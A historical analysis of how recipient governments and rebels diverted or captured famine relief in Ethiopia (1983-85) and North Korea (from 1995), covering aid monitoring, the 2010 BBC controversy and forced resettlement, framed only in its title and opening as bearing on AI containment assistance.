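# Diversion of emergency aid by recipient governments: Ethiopia, North Korea and the lessons for AI containment assistance

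## The two famines and the relief operations

Emergency aid usually has to pass through the government of the stricken country, which can use it for its own purposes. The question here is how far a government can do this and what donors can do about it. Ethiopia from 1984 and North Korea from 1995 are two hard cases. Ethiopia's government was at war with many of the people who were starving, while North Korea's controlled both the food and the movements of anyone who wanted to see where it went. The same question would arise with AI containment assistance, meaning help from one state, company or international body to another state to stop or limit a dangerous AI event.

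### Ethiopia, 1983 to 1985

The Derg, a Marxist military government, ruled Ethiopia after the 1974 revolution overthrew Emperor Haile Selassie, and Mengistu Haile Mariam led it in the 1980s. In 1977 the country broke with the United States, until then its close ally, and turned to the Soviet Union for arms. Eritrean rebels had been fighting the state since 1961, and by the 1980s the Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF) was leading that war. The Tigrayan People's Liberation Front (TPLF) was running a guerrilla campaign in the neighbouring province of Tigray. *The United States' Response To The Ethiopian Food Crisis* (1985), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress, estimated that rebels controlled about 85 per cent of Tigray. That control was loose. TPLF fighters could go almost anywhere because most people supported them, but the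 army could still force its way into most places, though it could not hold them.

*Evil Days* (1991) is a history of the wars by Africa Watch, the African division of Human Rights Watch. Its chapter on Tigray, *Counter-Insurgency and Famine in Tigray and Its Borderlands, 1980-84*, argues that the famine was well under way before the drought that most people remember as its cause. National food production in 1982 and 1983 was above its mid-1970s level. At Kobo, close to the worst-hit area, the main rains were poor in 1983, but the spring rains did not collapse until 1984, when they dropped from 270 millimetres to 19. Yet the price of grain in eastern Tigray had risen from about 100 birr a quintal in late 1981 to 165 a year later, and by February 1983 destitute people were pouring into the relief shelters. The chapter's explanation is that army offensives in a surplus-producing district, air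 raids on markets and controls on travel stopped grain and labourers from moving between areas that had food and areas that did not.

This argument is stronger on prices and migration than on harvests, because nobody has reliable crop figures for Tigray and a local harvest can collapse without showing in the national total. But if the argument is even partly right, the government that asked for help had done much to cause the emergency.

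The government's own relief agency, the Relief and Rehabilitation Commission (RRC), and the aid agencies raised the alarm repeatedly in 1983 and 1984, according to World Peace Foundation's *Ethiopia*. In March 1984 the RRC told donors that the country needed another 400,000 tonnes of food that year. Donors doubted this, and several had refused in February to commit more food until someone showed them that the need was real. In December 1982 the charity Catholic Relief Services had asked the US government for only 838 tonnes for Tigray's capital. Approval took five months, and GAO traced the delay partly to fears of diversion and to the difficulty of checking needs in a country that restricted foreigners' travel. The Derg made things worse. From November 1983 to April 1984, one of the two main ports turned food away and gave priority to cement and other Eastern bloc cargo. From May the government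 stopped talking about the famine while it prepared to celebrate its tenth anniversary in September.

On 23 October 1984 the BBC broadcast a film of people starving at Korem, on the border between Tigray and the province of Wollo. Aid from the US Agency for International Development (USAID) rose from 23 million dollars in the 1984 financial year to 350 million in the next. Human Rights Watch's chapter *War and the Use of Relief as a Weapon in Eritrea, 1984-88* puts total assistance at 361 million dollars in 1983, 417 million in 1984 and 784 million in 1985, using totals from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The Los Angeles Times' *Relief Poured In, but Help to Avert Another Famine Is Scarce* gives a higher figure for 1985, 1.5 billion dollars, which seems to include private giving.

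Western countries, which opposed the Derg, supplied about 90 per cent of the famine aid to Ethiopia. The Derg's allies in the Soviet bloc sent little beyond military vehicles to carry the food. In *The International Politics of Famine Relief Operations*, Bello (1990) also concluded from a study of donors that Ethiopia's political opponents answered its appeal more readily than its allies did.

Far more food went to the government side of the war than to rebel-held areas. Between November 1984 and October 1985 donors delivered about 975,000 tonnes to the government side, where the RRC and foreign voluntary agencies distributed it. Catholic Relief Services and World Vision were among the largest agencies. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a French medical organisation, also worked there until the government expelled it in 1985. A United Nations office in Addis Ababa under Kurt Jansson coordinated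 the effort. About 80,000 tonnes went to rebel-held areas through the cross-border operation. The relief wings of the two fronts, the Eritrean Relief Association and the Relief Society of Tigray, trucked this food in from Sudan at night because the air force bombed the trucks by day.

In December 1984 diplomats and relief staff in Addis Ababa estimated that the government could reach only 22 per cent of the famine-stricken population. The two relief associations had access to most of the rest. Given the tonnages, the government side would have received roughly forty times as much food per hungry person. The true ratio must have been lower, since the army opened up more of Tigray between February and April 1985 and many people walked to government-held towns to be fed. Even so, only an enormous error could account for the whole imbalance.

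Donors had reasons to use the government route, which Human Rights Watch describes as quicker, cheaper and more public. Publicity was a particular advantage. The Derg refused to accept the cross-border operation as legitimate, so it had to stay clandestine and could not host visiting politicians and television crews. Meanwhile the government was pursuing its own plans. Four days after the BBC film, the army opened its largest offensive in Eritrea for two and a half years. At about the same time, the authorities launched resettlement, the programme of moving people from the north to the south and west.

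### North Korea from 1995

North Korea's government faced no rebels and controlled the whole country. Haggard and Noland (2005), in *Hunger and Human Rights*, call it a "hard" state, in contrast to the failed states and war zones where relief agencies often work.

North Korea's food problem began well before the floods that made it famous. Less than about a fifth of the land is arable, but the government insisted on growing the country's food at home. That took large amounts of fertiliser, insecticide and electricity for irrigation, which depended on cheap Soviet supplies. As the Soviet Union collapsed and China began to ask for hard currency, industry failed, and then harvests did too. National income fell by 46 per cent between 1990 and 1998, according to Kim, a South Korean government statistician, in *The Demographic Impacts of Prolonged Famine in North Korea*.

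Farm workers, about 30 per cent of the population, mostly received a yearly allotment of grain at harvest. Almost everyone else got rations once or twice a month from the Public Distribution System (PDS). The size of the ration depended on age and occupation. Officially, a heavy labourer was due 800 grams of grain a day, an ordinary worker 600, an old or disabled person 300 and a child under three between 100 and 200. Quality also varied. High officials got pure rice through separate channels, while an ordinary worker outside the capital got three parts rice to seven parts maize. Occupation depended in turn on a political classification of family background and loyalty, so political rank affected how much food people received long before foreign aid arrived.

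The PDS was already failing. The government cut rations in 1987 and in 1991 launched a campaign urging people to eat two meals a day. Most refugees whom researchers later interviewed said that by 1994 the system had collapsed where they lived. Refugees are not a random sample, but Haggard and Noland also find signs in North Korea's own data that death rates had risen by 1994 at the latest.

In the spring of 1995 the North Korean government asked Japan and South Korea for food, and the first ship sailed in June. The great floods came in July and August. Kim puts the number of displaced people at 5.2 million, nearly a quarter of the population, which is hard to believe without an independent count. The floods were politically useful because they let a state with an ideology of self-reliance appeal to the whole world without admitting failure. The government renamed its liaison office for donors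 the Flood Damage Rehabilitation Committee.

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN food aid agency, became the main international channel for food aid. According to GAO's *North Korea Restricts Food Aid Monitoring* (1999), it had three staff in the capital, Pyongyang, in 1995, one of them a full-time monitor, and the authorities distributed 20,000 tonnes of its food in a few of the country's 211 counties. By 1999 it had 46 staff, about 19 of them monitors, in six offices. They were responsible for hundreds of thousands of tonnes across 162 counties, though the government restricted where they could go. The programme aimed to help feed 6.5 million of the country's roughly 23.5 million people.

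The United States, which had no diplomatic relations with North Korea, provided more than four-fifths of WFP's food there in 1998. Over ten years, donors worldwide committed more than 2 billion dollars in food aid, including over 600 million from the United States. WFP estimated that China had sent more than 2 million tonnes of food between 1995 and 1999, some as gifts and some as subsidised sales, on terms that outsiders did not know.

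### From the donor to the household

A donor government typically pledges grain to WFP and ships it to the stricken country. The food generally becomes the recipient government's property when the ship reaches port or the train crosses the border. In most countries, including North Korea, the government is also responsible for distributing it. Under an agreement with WFP, the government promises to deliver the food to the agreed recipients, let WFP observe, and account for the food afterwards. If it breaks the agreement, WFP's executive director can withdraw assistance or ask for the food back. An official who diverts a truckload is therefore breaking a contract with WFP, the donor's agent, but the food already belongs to his own state.

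In North Korea, officials handled the food at every stage between the port and the recipient, and they also wrote the paperwork. WFP and the authorities drew up and signed a plan setting out how much each warehouse would get. North Korean officials then loaded the trucks and filled in a waybill for each, stating its cargo and destination. The trucks took the food to a county warehouse, where it usually stayed until the manager released it to some of the roughly 43,000 nurseries, schools, hospitals and other institutions on the programme's books, which fed the children and patients. In 1998 about a third of the food went instead to unemployed labourers in exchange for work on farmland and similar projects.

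More organisations handled the aid in Ethiopia. The RRC moved the food that donors consigned to it, and the voluntary agencies ran their own feeding centres where the government let them work. Neither could operate freely in the war zones. In Eritrea and Tigray, a committee of officials decided on allocations, with only one member from the RRC. Food for rebel-held areas bypassed the government entirely. The relief associations trucked it in from Sudan, and committees appointed by local people distributed it.

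### How many died

Africa Watch estimates that famine killed at least 400,000 people in northern Ethiopia between 1983 and 1985, excluding those killed by resettlement. It counts about 3.1 million people affected in the worst areas in the first year and 3.3 million across the north in the second, or 6.4 million person-years. Scattered surveys suggest a death rate of about 70 per thousand a year, compared with a normal rate of 20. The extra 50 per thousand gives 320,000 deaths, and disease in the crowded relief camps adds about 80,000. Raising the number of people affected and the death rate by a quarter each, and using a higher count for the camps, gives 590,000.

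Kidane (1990), in *Mortality Estimates of the 1984–1985 Ethiopian Famine*, estimated as many as 700,000 deaths by surveying famine victims in resettlement areas, whose life expectancy at birth had dropped to about six years. These people had been through resettlement as well as hunger, so their death rates may not be representative of other famine victims. The United Nations' figure of one million, still cited today, is not based on a systematic survey. The estimates differ mainly because nobody knew how many people lived in the famine zone or counted the dead outside the camps, and the government discouraged attempts to find out.

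Estimates of deaths in the North Korean famine vary even more widely. Goodkind and West (2001), in *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact*, found conjectures from about 200,000 to 3 million or more. One source for the 3 million was Hwang Jang-yop, a senior official who had defected and cited reports from local party branches. Another was the economist Nicholas Eberstadt, who inferred it from the number of delegates in the national assembly, each of whom was supposed to represent 30,000 people. Kim rejects the inference because North Korea had changed the rule on delegates in 1992. Goodkind and West themselves applied the pattern of deaths in China's 1958–1961 famine to a nutrition survey of North Korean children and estimated 600,000 to 1 million deaths. Haggard and Noland (2008), in *Famine in North Korea Redux?*, give the same range.

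Then a second census, taken in 2008, let demographers work out how many people had gone missing since the first in 1993. Kim estimated 482,000 excess deaths between 1994 and 2005. *Demographic Changes in North Korea (1993-2008)* (Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek, 2012) uses the same two censuses. It attributes 240,000 to 420,000 deaths to the famine itself, but 600,000 to 850,000 to the whole decline in living conditions from 1993 to 2008, so much of the disagreement is about which deaths to count. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines synthesis table* (2025) lists 330,000 for 1995 to 1997. Estimates normally drift down like this. Our World in Data quotes the foundation's observation that better demography generally lowers the early estimates of journalists and other contemporaries.

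The census-based figures, which put the famine's toll at roughly a quarter to half a million deaths, deserve more weight than the older ones. But both censuses came from the North Korean government, and Kim had to adjust for a gap in the 1993 census. Its regional population total exceeds its total by age by 691,027 people, nearly all men, probably because the age tables leave out soldiers, key party officials and prisoners.

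## What counts as diversion

People use "diversion" for at least five practices. For example, a clerk may steal the aid, soldiers may eat it, or hungry families may eat it in a place where the army wants them to be. The practices differ in whether goods go missing, whether anyone breaks the agreement with the donor, and whether an auditor would notice.

| Practice | Do goods go missing? | Does it break the agreement? | Would an auditor notice? |
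|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft or resale by individuals.** A storeman steals sacks, or a family sells part of its ration. | Stolen goods do. A resold ration had already reached the right family. | Theft does. Resale by the recipient usually does not. | A stock count reveals theft. Only a visit to the market reveals resale. |
| **Official reassignment.** Officials send food to people outside the agreed group, such as soldiers. | Yes, for the people who were due to get it. | Yes. | Only by checking deliveries against something other than the officials' own papers. |
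| **Loans and swaps between government stores.** One agency takes grain and replaces it later. | For a time, or for good if nobody repays. | Yes, if the donor had a right to know first. | Yes, by counting the stock before repayment or finding honest records of the loan. |
| **Control over where people go.** The government feeds hungry civilians, but only in places that suit it. | No. | Often not, unless the agreement covers location or freedom of movement. | No. The books show a successful delivery. |
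| **Freed resources.** Aid covers a cost that the government would otherwise have paid, and it spends the savings elsewhere. | No. | Usually not. | Not from the aid accounts. |

A narrow definition of diversion covers theft, reassignment and loans, which all leave the goods, at least temporarily, somewhere other than where the donor and the government agreed they should be. A wide definition adds freed resources and control over movement, which benefit the government even when all the goods arrive. "Capture" is a better word for this kind of gain. The two can overlap, as when a government diverts donated grain to feed its army and so also captures the operation. A storeman who sells a sack of grain for his own profit has only diverted it.

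### Vegetable oil, borrowed grain and Soviet arms

GAO describes three allegations from 1983 that show how hard it can be to tell these practices apart.

In November the US embassy reported that donated American vegetable oil was on sale in local markets. Catholic Relief Services, the charity suspected of losing it, checked the contract numbers on the cans and found that none matched any oil it had received in Ethiopia. Travel restrictions and poor security kept USAID from finishing its own investigation until mid-May 1984. Its staff attributed the sales to petty theft and to people selling their own rations, and considered the level normal for any feeding programme. That seems reasonable, although GAO does not explain where the cans came from if the charity had never received them. Resale is also weak evidence of abuse, since a family that sells its oil to buy grain may eat better as a result.

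Meanwhile, Catholic Relief Services was waiting for an answer to its request for 16,000 tonnes of food, meant to feed about 55,000 families in Tigray and Eritrea for nine months. In April USAID told the charity that the answer would be delayed further because the question of the oil was unresolved. USAID approved half the request on 18 May, a week after its team finished visiting Ethiopia. The oil was only one cause of the six-month wait, because donors also believed that the country already had enough food. But the suspicion probably harmed hungry people more than the pilfering did.

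The allegation about 15,000 tonnes of WFP grain was more serious. In December 1983 London's Sunday Times reported the claims of an Ethiopian relief official who had defected with a document. He said that the grain had gone to two other government agencies instead of the RRC, and that officials had then falsified papers to mislead a WFP auditor. WFP investigated and concluded that the RRC had exchanged the grain without giving WFP the required advance notice, and that the intended recipients had received roughly the same amount of other grain in its place.

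Both accounts start with the wrong agency holding donated grain. An auditor who counted the stock at that point would have found a shortage, but could not have known whether it was a loan or a theft, because that depended on what officials did next. Repayment would not have helped anyone who went hungry in the meantime, and GAO gives no dates for the exchange, so it is impossible to say whether anyone did. An agency can also repay a loan and still have lied about it, and GAO does not mention the allegedly false papers in its summary of WFP's findings. WFP evidently thought its controls had been too weak, since it set up a new reporting and monitoring system afterwards.

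In March 1983, the Sunday Times reported that most of the food the European Economic Community was sending to northern Ethiopia was going to the army, or to the Soviet Union as payment for arms. The Community had already investigated this claim in February and found it false, and a WFP inquiry reached the same conclusion. GAO describes the 15,000 tonnes as WFP food in one passage and as European food in another, the same food that the article said was going to the Soviet Union. If the food was European, a swap between Ethiopian agencies may have given rise to the story about arms.

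The two inquiries' agreement is good evidence against the claim that most of the food for the north went to soldiers or left the country, because a shortfall that large should have been obvious at the relief centres. The inquiries are much weaker evidence that soldiers ate none of it, because the government restricted foreigners' travel and its own figures could be wildly wrong. According to Africa Watch, the government consistently overlooked a million people in Tigray and invented half a million returning refugees. Officials could have recorded diverted grain as issued to those refugees without leaving a gap in the accounts.

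The March story also delayed unrelated aid. USAID would not approve Catholic Relief Services' earlier request for 838 tonnes until it had details of the European inquiry, although the allegation concerned neither American food nor the charity.

### When every sack arrives

Brian Barder, the British ambassador to Ethiopia from 1982 to 1986, investigated some later allegations with the Canadian ambassador on behalf of the UN relief coordinator. The allegations were that food was going to government soldiers or being sold in markets. Barder (2010), in *Famine relief aid to Ethiopia diverted?*, recalls that the two ambassadors could identify the misunderstanding each time. He writes that virtually all the specific allegations on the government side proved unfounded, and that the few genuine abuses stopped immediately. Barder was defending an operation he had helped run, but he had also done some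 of the checking, so his account deserves weight on the kinds of abuse he was looking for.

American intelligence analysts described the same operation very differently. According to the CIA's *Ethiopia: Economy in Crisis*, written in June 1985, the government had refused to authorise relief for rebel-held areas and had denied travel permits to aid officials. In March it had agreed with Western donors that more food should go to the rebel-held north, but it would allow distribution only where it was clearly in control. A policy like this gives hungry people a strong reason to move to government territory, even if no food is stolen. The CIA (1986) reported that by April 1986 ruling-party officials dominated famine relief as well as resettlement.

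The 1985 paper also relays a US embassy report that the government had shipped some food intended for the north to resettlement areas instead. This case is hard to classify. It is reassignment, because the food went to the wrong place, but the food presumably fed people from the north, many of whom might have qualified for it if they had stayed at home. Anyone who objects mainly to how the government moved these people is objecting to control over movement, and would object even if the donor had agreed to the delivery.

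Much of this came from the embassy of a country on bad terms with the Derg, so it warrants some caution. The analysts also thought the government would not hesitate to divert relief to the army if soldiers ran short of food. This forecast is not evidence that the government had done so.

Resources freed by aid are even harder to identify. Country Studies' *The Politics of Drought and Famine* states that the large inflow of relief let the regime spend more of its budget on suppressing the rebellions. Many US officials made a similar argument at the time about foreign exchange. Testing these claims requires knowing what the government would have bought without aid. If it would have let people starve rather than buy food for them, the aid did not free any of its money for other uses.

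### The BBC and the rebels' weapons

The best-known story about diversion in Ethiopia concerns the rebels rather than the government. On 4 March 2010 the BBC World Service broadcast an investigation by its Africa editor, Martin Plaut, in the series *Assignment*. It reported claims that the TPLF and its relief wing, the Relief Society of Tigray, had spent famine aid on arms to fight the Ethiopian government. These claims are not evidence of what the Derg did with the much larger amount of aid it received.

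One of Plaut's two main witnesses, former TPLF member Gebremedhin Araya, said he had dressed up as a Muslim merchant and sold an agent of the charity Christian Aid a consignment of grain with sacks of sand hidden underneath. He said he then gave the money to TPLF leaders, including Meles Zenawi, who was Ethiopia's prime minister by the time of the broadcast. Meles's office would not comment, according to UPI's *Ethiopia famine aid spent on weapons* (2010). The other main witness, former TPLF commander Aregawi Berhe, said that 100 million dollars of aid had passed through the TPLF in 1985 and that 95 per cent of it had gone on weapons or on building up the Marxist-Leninist party inside the movement.

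The programme also cited Robert Houdek, a former senior American diplomat in Ethiopia, and a CIA assessment from April 1985. Afrik-News's *Ethiopia: Aid money was spent on arms* gives the assessment's title as *Ethiopia: Political and Security Impact of the Drought*. In its key sentence, the CIA concluded that "insurgent organizations" were raising money for relief as publicity about the famine grew, and that some of it was "almost certainly being diverted for military purposes". The sentence gives no amount and does not single out the TPLF.

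If Araya and Aregawi were telling the truth, selling sand as grain was official reassignment rather than ordinary theft, because the money went to the movement and not to the man in disguise. Cash made this easier because an agency that buys grain locally gets a receipt for the full quantity, and an auditor who checks the receipt but not the sacks will find nothing wrong.

The evidence that some diversion took place is fairly good, since Araya described a fraud that he said he had committed himself, and the CIA reached its judgement at the time. The evidence for the 95 per cent figure is poor. As Barder pointed out, at least one of the accusers had fallen out with the TPLF and may have wanted to discredit it. Aregawi's total of 100 million dollars is also hard to believe. American food aid to Ethiopia was worth about 450 dollars a tonne on average, according to GAO's figures. At that price,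 the roughly 80,000 tonnes that went to rebel-held areas in the year from November 1984 were worth about 36 million dollars, and the Eritreans received part of that. For Aregawi's total to be right, the TPLF must also have received a great deal of cash.

Stephen King, who had worked with the Catholic agencies operating from Sudan, told the programme that if the rebels had conned them, it was "on a very small scale". Michael Hornsby, a listener who reported this remark in a comment on Barder's post, thought Plaut had been careful to limit the claims to rebel-held areas.

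Much of the audience understood the programme differently, because it used music from Band Aid, the charity the musician Bob Geldof founded to raise money for the famine, and the BBC's publicity was careless. One BBC news bulletin announced that rebels had siphoned off millions of pounds of Band Aid money. The Band Aid Trust complained, and the BBC's *Analysis of complaints* (2010) sets out the decision of its Editorial Complaints Unit.

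The unit found that *Assignment* had implied that its claims covered money from Band Aid and the Live Aid concerts, when none of its evidence did. The CIA assessment could not have applied to Band Aid. The programme had also failed to make clear how questionable Aregawi's evidence was and, in its interview requests to Geldof, how serious the allegation was. But the unit rejected the complaint that the programme had relied too heavily on Araya. It also rejected the complaint that listeners would think most of the aid for Ethiopia had been spent on arms, because the programme had said that the claims concerned Tigray and that much aid had served its purpose.

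In November the BBC apologised on television, radio and online, saying that there was "no evidence" for the statements about Band Aid's money and that it should not have broadcast them. It did not withdraw the claim that the TPLF had diverted aid. According to The Independent's *BBC apologises over Live Aid money reports*, the complaints unit considered it perfectly valid to report claims that rebels had spent some relief money on weapons.

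Barder thought the apology was too narrow. In *BBC apology to Band Aid over Ethiopian famine aid is not enough*, he complained that thousands of people still believed rebels had stolen nearly all the aid for Ethiopia, when the allegations covered at most 3 to 4 per cent of it. The journalist Edward Girardet had sided with the BBC in March, arguing in *The BBC was right to report claims of aid abuse in Ethiopia* (2010) that all sides manipulate aid in wars and famines and that reporters should say so. The BBC was entitled to investigate the TPLF, but a claim about a small cross-border operation turned into a claim about the whole relief effort, and the apology did little to correct that.

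### A narrow definition or a wide one?

A narrow definition is useful mainly because investigators can show that an accusation is false. They could check whether most of Europe's food aid had gone to soldiers or to the Soviet Union, and they cleared the Ethiopian government. If investigators find a breach, the donor can cite the contract.

An operation can pass this test and still help one side win a war. A hungry farmer who joins a militia in return for a ration counts as a hungry person fed, and so does a family that walks to a garrison town because the government lets no food reach its village. The narrow definition also gets some priorities wrong, because it counts the RRC's failure to notify WFP about a swap but not a feeding centre that officials have placed to empty rebel territory. A government that knows what the auditors are counting has a strong incentive to use methods that fall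 outside the definition.

A wide definition is closer to what donors worry about. GAO found four main concerns within the US government in 1983 and 1984, and only one was about diversion or misuse in the ordinary sense. The others were whether there was an emergency, whether food was reaching the people who most needed it, and whether it was propping up an unfriendly government. Similar worries returned a generation later, when Ethiopian opposition figures accused a new ruling party of steering development aid to its supporters and withholding it from its opponents. Donors commissioned a study of the allegations, published in 2010, and called the problem "distortion" (Oxford University Press, 2011). Giving aid to a party supporter who is poor enough to qualify is not theft, but it is still an abuse if an equally poor neighbour is refused aid because of how the neighbour votes.

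However, a wide enough definition covers almost any aid to almost any government, since relief nearly always saves the authorities some money or earns them some credit. A government cannot easily disprove a charge about its motives, or about what it would have done without help, so a donor that dislikes it can always find a reason to send nothing. Policy concerns of this kind helped to delay the 838 tonnes for Tigray's capital.

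This objection is much stronger against counting freed resources as diversion than against counting control over movement. Outsiders can often observe where the feeding centres are, whether people may leave them and whether trucks get permits to cross the front line. Donors can also write these points into the agreement, which makes refusing a permit as clear a breach as stealing grain. Where they have not done so, it is better to keep "diversion" for aid that goes to people or purposes outside the agreement and to judge capture separately. Percentages, such as the estimates of diversion in North Korea, make sense only for this narrower kind of diversion, because nobody can calculate what share of the grain contributed to emptying a village.

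## Food as a means of moving people: resettlement in Ethiopia

In November 1984, about three weeks after the BBC film from Korem, the Ethiopian government began moving people from the northern highlands to the south and west. It told its citizens and foreign donors that this was famine relief. Human Rights Watch's *Resettlement*, a chapter of Africa Watch's *Evil Days*, gives the target as 1.5 million people, while the CIA's *Ethiopia's Forced Resettlement Program* (1987) gives 1.2 million. These figures may describe the same plan at different dates, since *The Politics of Famine in Ethiopia* (1985), by the American research group Cultural Survival, counted 300,000 people already moved and 1.2 million still to go.

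The resettlement took place in three phases: November 1984 to May 1985, October 1985 to January 1986, and November 1987 to March 1988. Human Rights Watch puts the total for all three at about 600,000 people. But the CIA and Cutler (1988), in *The Development of the 1983-85 Famine in Northern Ethiopia*, both estimated that nearly 600,000 had been moved before the third phase began, so the final figure was probably somewhat higher.

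According to government statistics, about 80 per cent of the settlers came from Tigray, Wollo and Gonder, and nearly all of them went to four provinces in the west and south-west. Some joined existing villages, whose residents had to give them land and build houses for them. Others went to new settlements, most of which the state ran as collective farms. There they earned points for their work and could tend a private garden of 1,000 square metres outside working hours.

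Moving people south was an established idea and a reasonable one. Up to a million northerners had migrated that way between 1950 and 1974, mostly on their own initiative. According to Giordano Sivini, whom an Italian aid fund sent to Wollo in 1986, the World Bank had recommended resettlement as a remedy for famine. But the state had managed it badly. It moved 187,000 people between 1974 and 1984, and 70,000 settlers still needed food aid at the end of that period. The RRC, the government's relief agency, stopped the work in 1983 to find out what had gone wrong. Its review, finished in September 1984, recommended going slowly, on a small scale, with oxen instead of tractors, but two months later the government did the opposite.

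### The land in the north and the south-west

The RRC described much of the north as an "uninhabitable wasteland" with hardly any proper rain since the early 1970s. The CIA checked this against rainfall records, soil maps, satellite images and the census. In an average year, Gonder and western Wollo got about as much rain as the resettlement areas. Several of those areas got about 1,000 millimetres a year, while crops need 350 to 400 millimetres. Rainfall was marginal only in Tigray.

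The growing season in the south-west, at about 200 days, was also no longer than in the areas the settlers had left. Settlers from Wollo were giving up an advantage, because Wollo's spring rains allow a second crop, which can supply up to half the food in the districts that grow it. Of the settlements the CIA examined, only Jarso had any prospect of a second crop.

The government's figures implied 2.89 people for each hectare of northern farmland. The CIA's estimates were below 1.5, a density it thought the land could support with modest improvements in farming. However, the CIA left Wollo out of the comparison because the part of the province it had surveyed contained no soil suitable for agriculture. By the government's count, more than 60 per cent of the settlers came from Wollo. The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that the whole north was worn out, but it does not show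 that the land most settlers left could have kept feeding them. The CIA also accepted that population growth might make it necessary to settle the south-west by 2000. Its other findings are somewhat easier to trust because this conclusion was awkward for the US government, which had refused to fund the programme.

The claim that the south-west was better farmland was partly true. Its soils were more fertile, but they were heavy clays that drained badly, and northern farmers had neither the equipment nor the experience to manage them. Much of the land was empty mainly because the tsetse fly, which carries sleeping sickness, kills cattle. In 1985 the authorities sent 1,000 oxen to the settlement at Pawe, and nearly all of them soon died, although one agronomist blamed poor care rather than the fly. Malaria, which was rare where the settlers came from, was common in the lowlands.

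Some of the land was already in use. Refugees from the south-west told Cultural Survival that officials had taken their fields and made them supply houses, tools and oxen for the settlers.

The settlements' harvests were poor. The CIA counted the huts in each settlement, assumed five people to a hut and allowed each person 198 kilograms of grain a year. On that basis, the 1985 harvest at Asosa, the most productive settlement it studied, could feed 16 per cent of the inhabitants for a year. With fewer than three people to a hut, the lowest estimate available, the share would have been about 28 per cent. A first harvest on newly cleared land is likely to be small, but according to Human Rights Watch, the settlements needed relief food every year from 1985 to 1991, including years when the settlers' home districts fed themselves.

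Haste explains part of this. Officials chose most sites within three weeks of the launch, without surveying soil or water, and Mengistu picked one of them, Metekel, from a helicopter. Conditions varied between settlements. Brigitte Vasset, MSF's medical coordinator at Korem, visited two in Kefa in March 1985 and found people adequately fed in uncrowded, mostly individual houses. Both were close to a large town and had opened early, and she wondered whether everyone who was going to die had already died.

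### Did people go willingly?

The government insisted that people moved willingly. The Spectator (1985), reviewing a book by the journalist Graham Hancock, repeated what he had heard in Ethiopia, that the problem was holding back those who had to stay rather than forcing people to go. Hancock later revised his view.

There was some truth in this at the start. Vasset thought that the first people to leave Korem had gone more or less voluntarily. Alula Pankhurst, an anthropologist who lived in a resettlement village, found that settlers had left because of a mixture of famine, coercion and social considerations. One settler told him that his family could not last from March, the hungry month, until the main harvest, and would never have left if they had found a way to survive until then. He had agreed to move permanently because of a temporary shortage, and would presumably have stayed if relief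 food had reached his village.

The official guidelines listed willingness as only one of several grounds for selection, so consent was not required. People could also be selected because they owed taxes, had eaten their seed, herded animals, or lived on land that the state wanted for conservation. A government survey found that 38 per cent of settlers fell into these other categories. Officials in Wollo called the approach *bego teseno*, which means coercion for a person's own good.

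Cultural Survival's researchers interviewed about 250 refugees in Sudan in early 1985 and found no escaped settler who had gone voluntarily. In *Food and Famine in Ethiopia*, his testimony to the US Congress that October, Clay said that they had chosen refugees at random at each location and interviewed them in private. He conceded that he did not know how well refugees represented people still in Ethiopia. This is a serious limitation, because settlers who had gone willingly and were content had no reason to walk to Sudan. Many of the 250 had never been settlers, since the survey also covered people who had come straight from Tigray and people who had lost their land in the south-west. The interviews cannot show what share of the 600,000 went under duress, but they are much more useful for learning how officials obtained settlers.

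### From the quota to the truck

Each northern district had to find a quota of settlers. Peasant associations, the village bodies through which the government registered farmers and distributed relief, did much of this work. According to Clay, an association had to nominate its settlers before it received any grain for its other members. This gave everyone in a hungry village a reason to want somebody else to go, and it gave the association's chairman a way to get rid of his enemies. People who had quarrelled with him or owed dues were likely to be nominated, as were young men whom officials suspected of sympathy with the rebels.

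If too few people volunteered, officials could make it harder to stay. At Korem in early 1985 they stopped MSF from giving out blankets, although the town's warehouses held nearly 20,000 and people were dying of cold. A relief official told The Washington Post that the government did not want famine victims to get too comfortable. In mid-March the RRC's official in Korem announced that nobody under 45 would receive food, and the rule lasted for several weeks. Both episodes appear in documents that Binet (2025) collected for MSF in *Famine and Forced Relocations in Ethiopia 1984-1986*. The government expelled MSF after it protested. An Oxfam nurse confirmed MSF's claim that officials withheld food, and a United Nations food monitor in Wollo recorded party officials ordering two church feeding centres to stop general rations during recruitment. A mission in another sub-district had to wait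 until resettlement there had finished.

The transit camps where settlers waited for transport had food. A reporter for The Times described camps that served two cooked meals a day half a mile from relief shelters that had gone without grain for weeks. Guards kept people from leaving once they had eaten. One settler compared the camp to a rat trap, and another told Alula Pankhurst that he and others would have slipped away after a full meal if they could have.

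The government's last resort was to seize people who came for food. Three-quarters of the Wollo settlers in Clay's sample said their association had sent them to a government centre to collect rations, and that officials had arrested them there. In Tigray, soldiers took people from markets and fields as well as from relief centres. On 10 February 1985, soldiers separated more than 200 men from their families at a Red Cross feeding centre near the provincial capital.

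Cutler reports that the escaped settlers from Wollo were 22 years old on average and those from Tigray 42. He infers that Tigrayans had learned to send only older people into the towns, while people in Wollo, who had received government food before, trusted the government more.

Cutler also describes how the method changed. During the first phase, there was so little food elsewhere that starving people volunteered for resettlement to eat. By October 1985, the RRC and the voluntary agencies were handing out rations across much of Wollo, and local officials could no longer fill their quotas. They therefore cut off take-home rations to draw people to the distribution points and rounded them up there. If he is right, relief close to people's homes hindered resettlement, and the government treated that relief as an obstacle.

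Whether feeding the settlers broke an agreement depended on the donor. The United States sent its aid through voluntary agencies and could forbid its use in the settlements. Most other Western aid went directly to the government, and the CIA found that it came without such controls.

### The grain for Wollo

Between June and September 1985 the RRC sent Wollo an average of 8,630 tonnes of grain a month, against an estimated need of 35,000. Wollo had about three million people, so this came to less than 3 kilograms each. Addis Ababa, with 1.4 million people and no famine, received 12,000 tonnes a month, or nearly 9 kilograms each. Over the next four months, as resettlement resumed, the RRC's deliveries to Wollo fell to 1,535 tonnes a month, or about half a kilogram each.

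These figures make the food shortage look worse than it was, because they leave out the voluntary agencies, which by October were feeding more than a million people in Wollo. They also rest largely on the work of John Mitchell, the UN food monitor in Wollo, who compiled them and had access to the province and the consignment records. Human Rights Watch and Cutler both rely on his review of the relief operation, so their accounts do not confirm each other.

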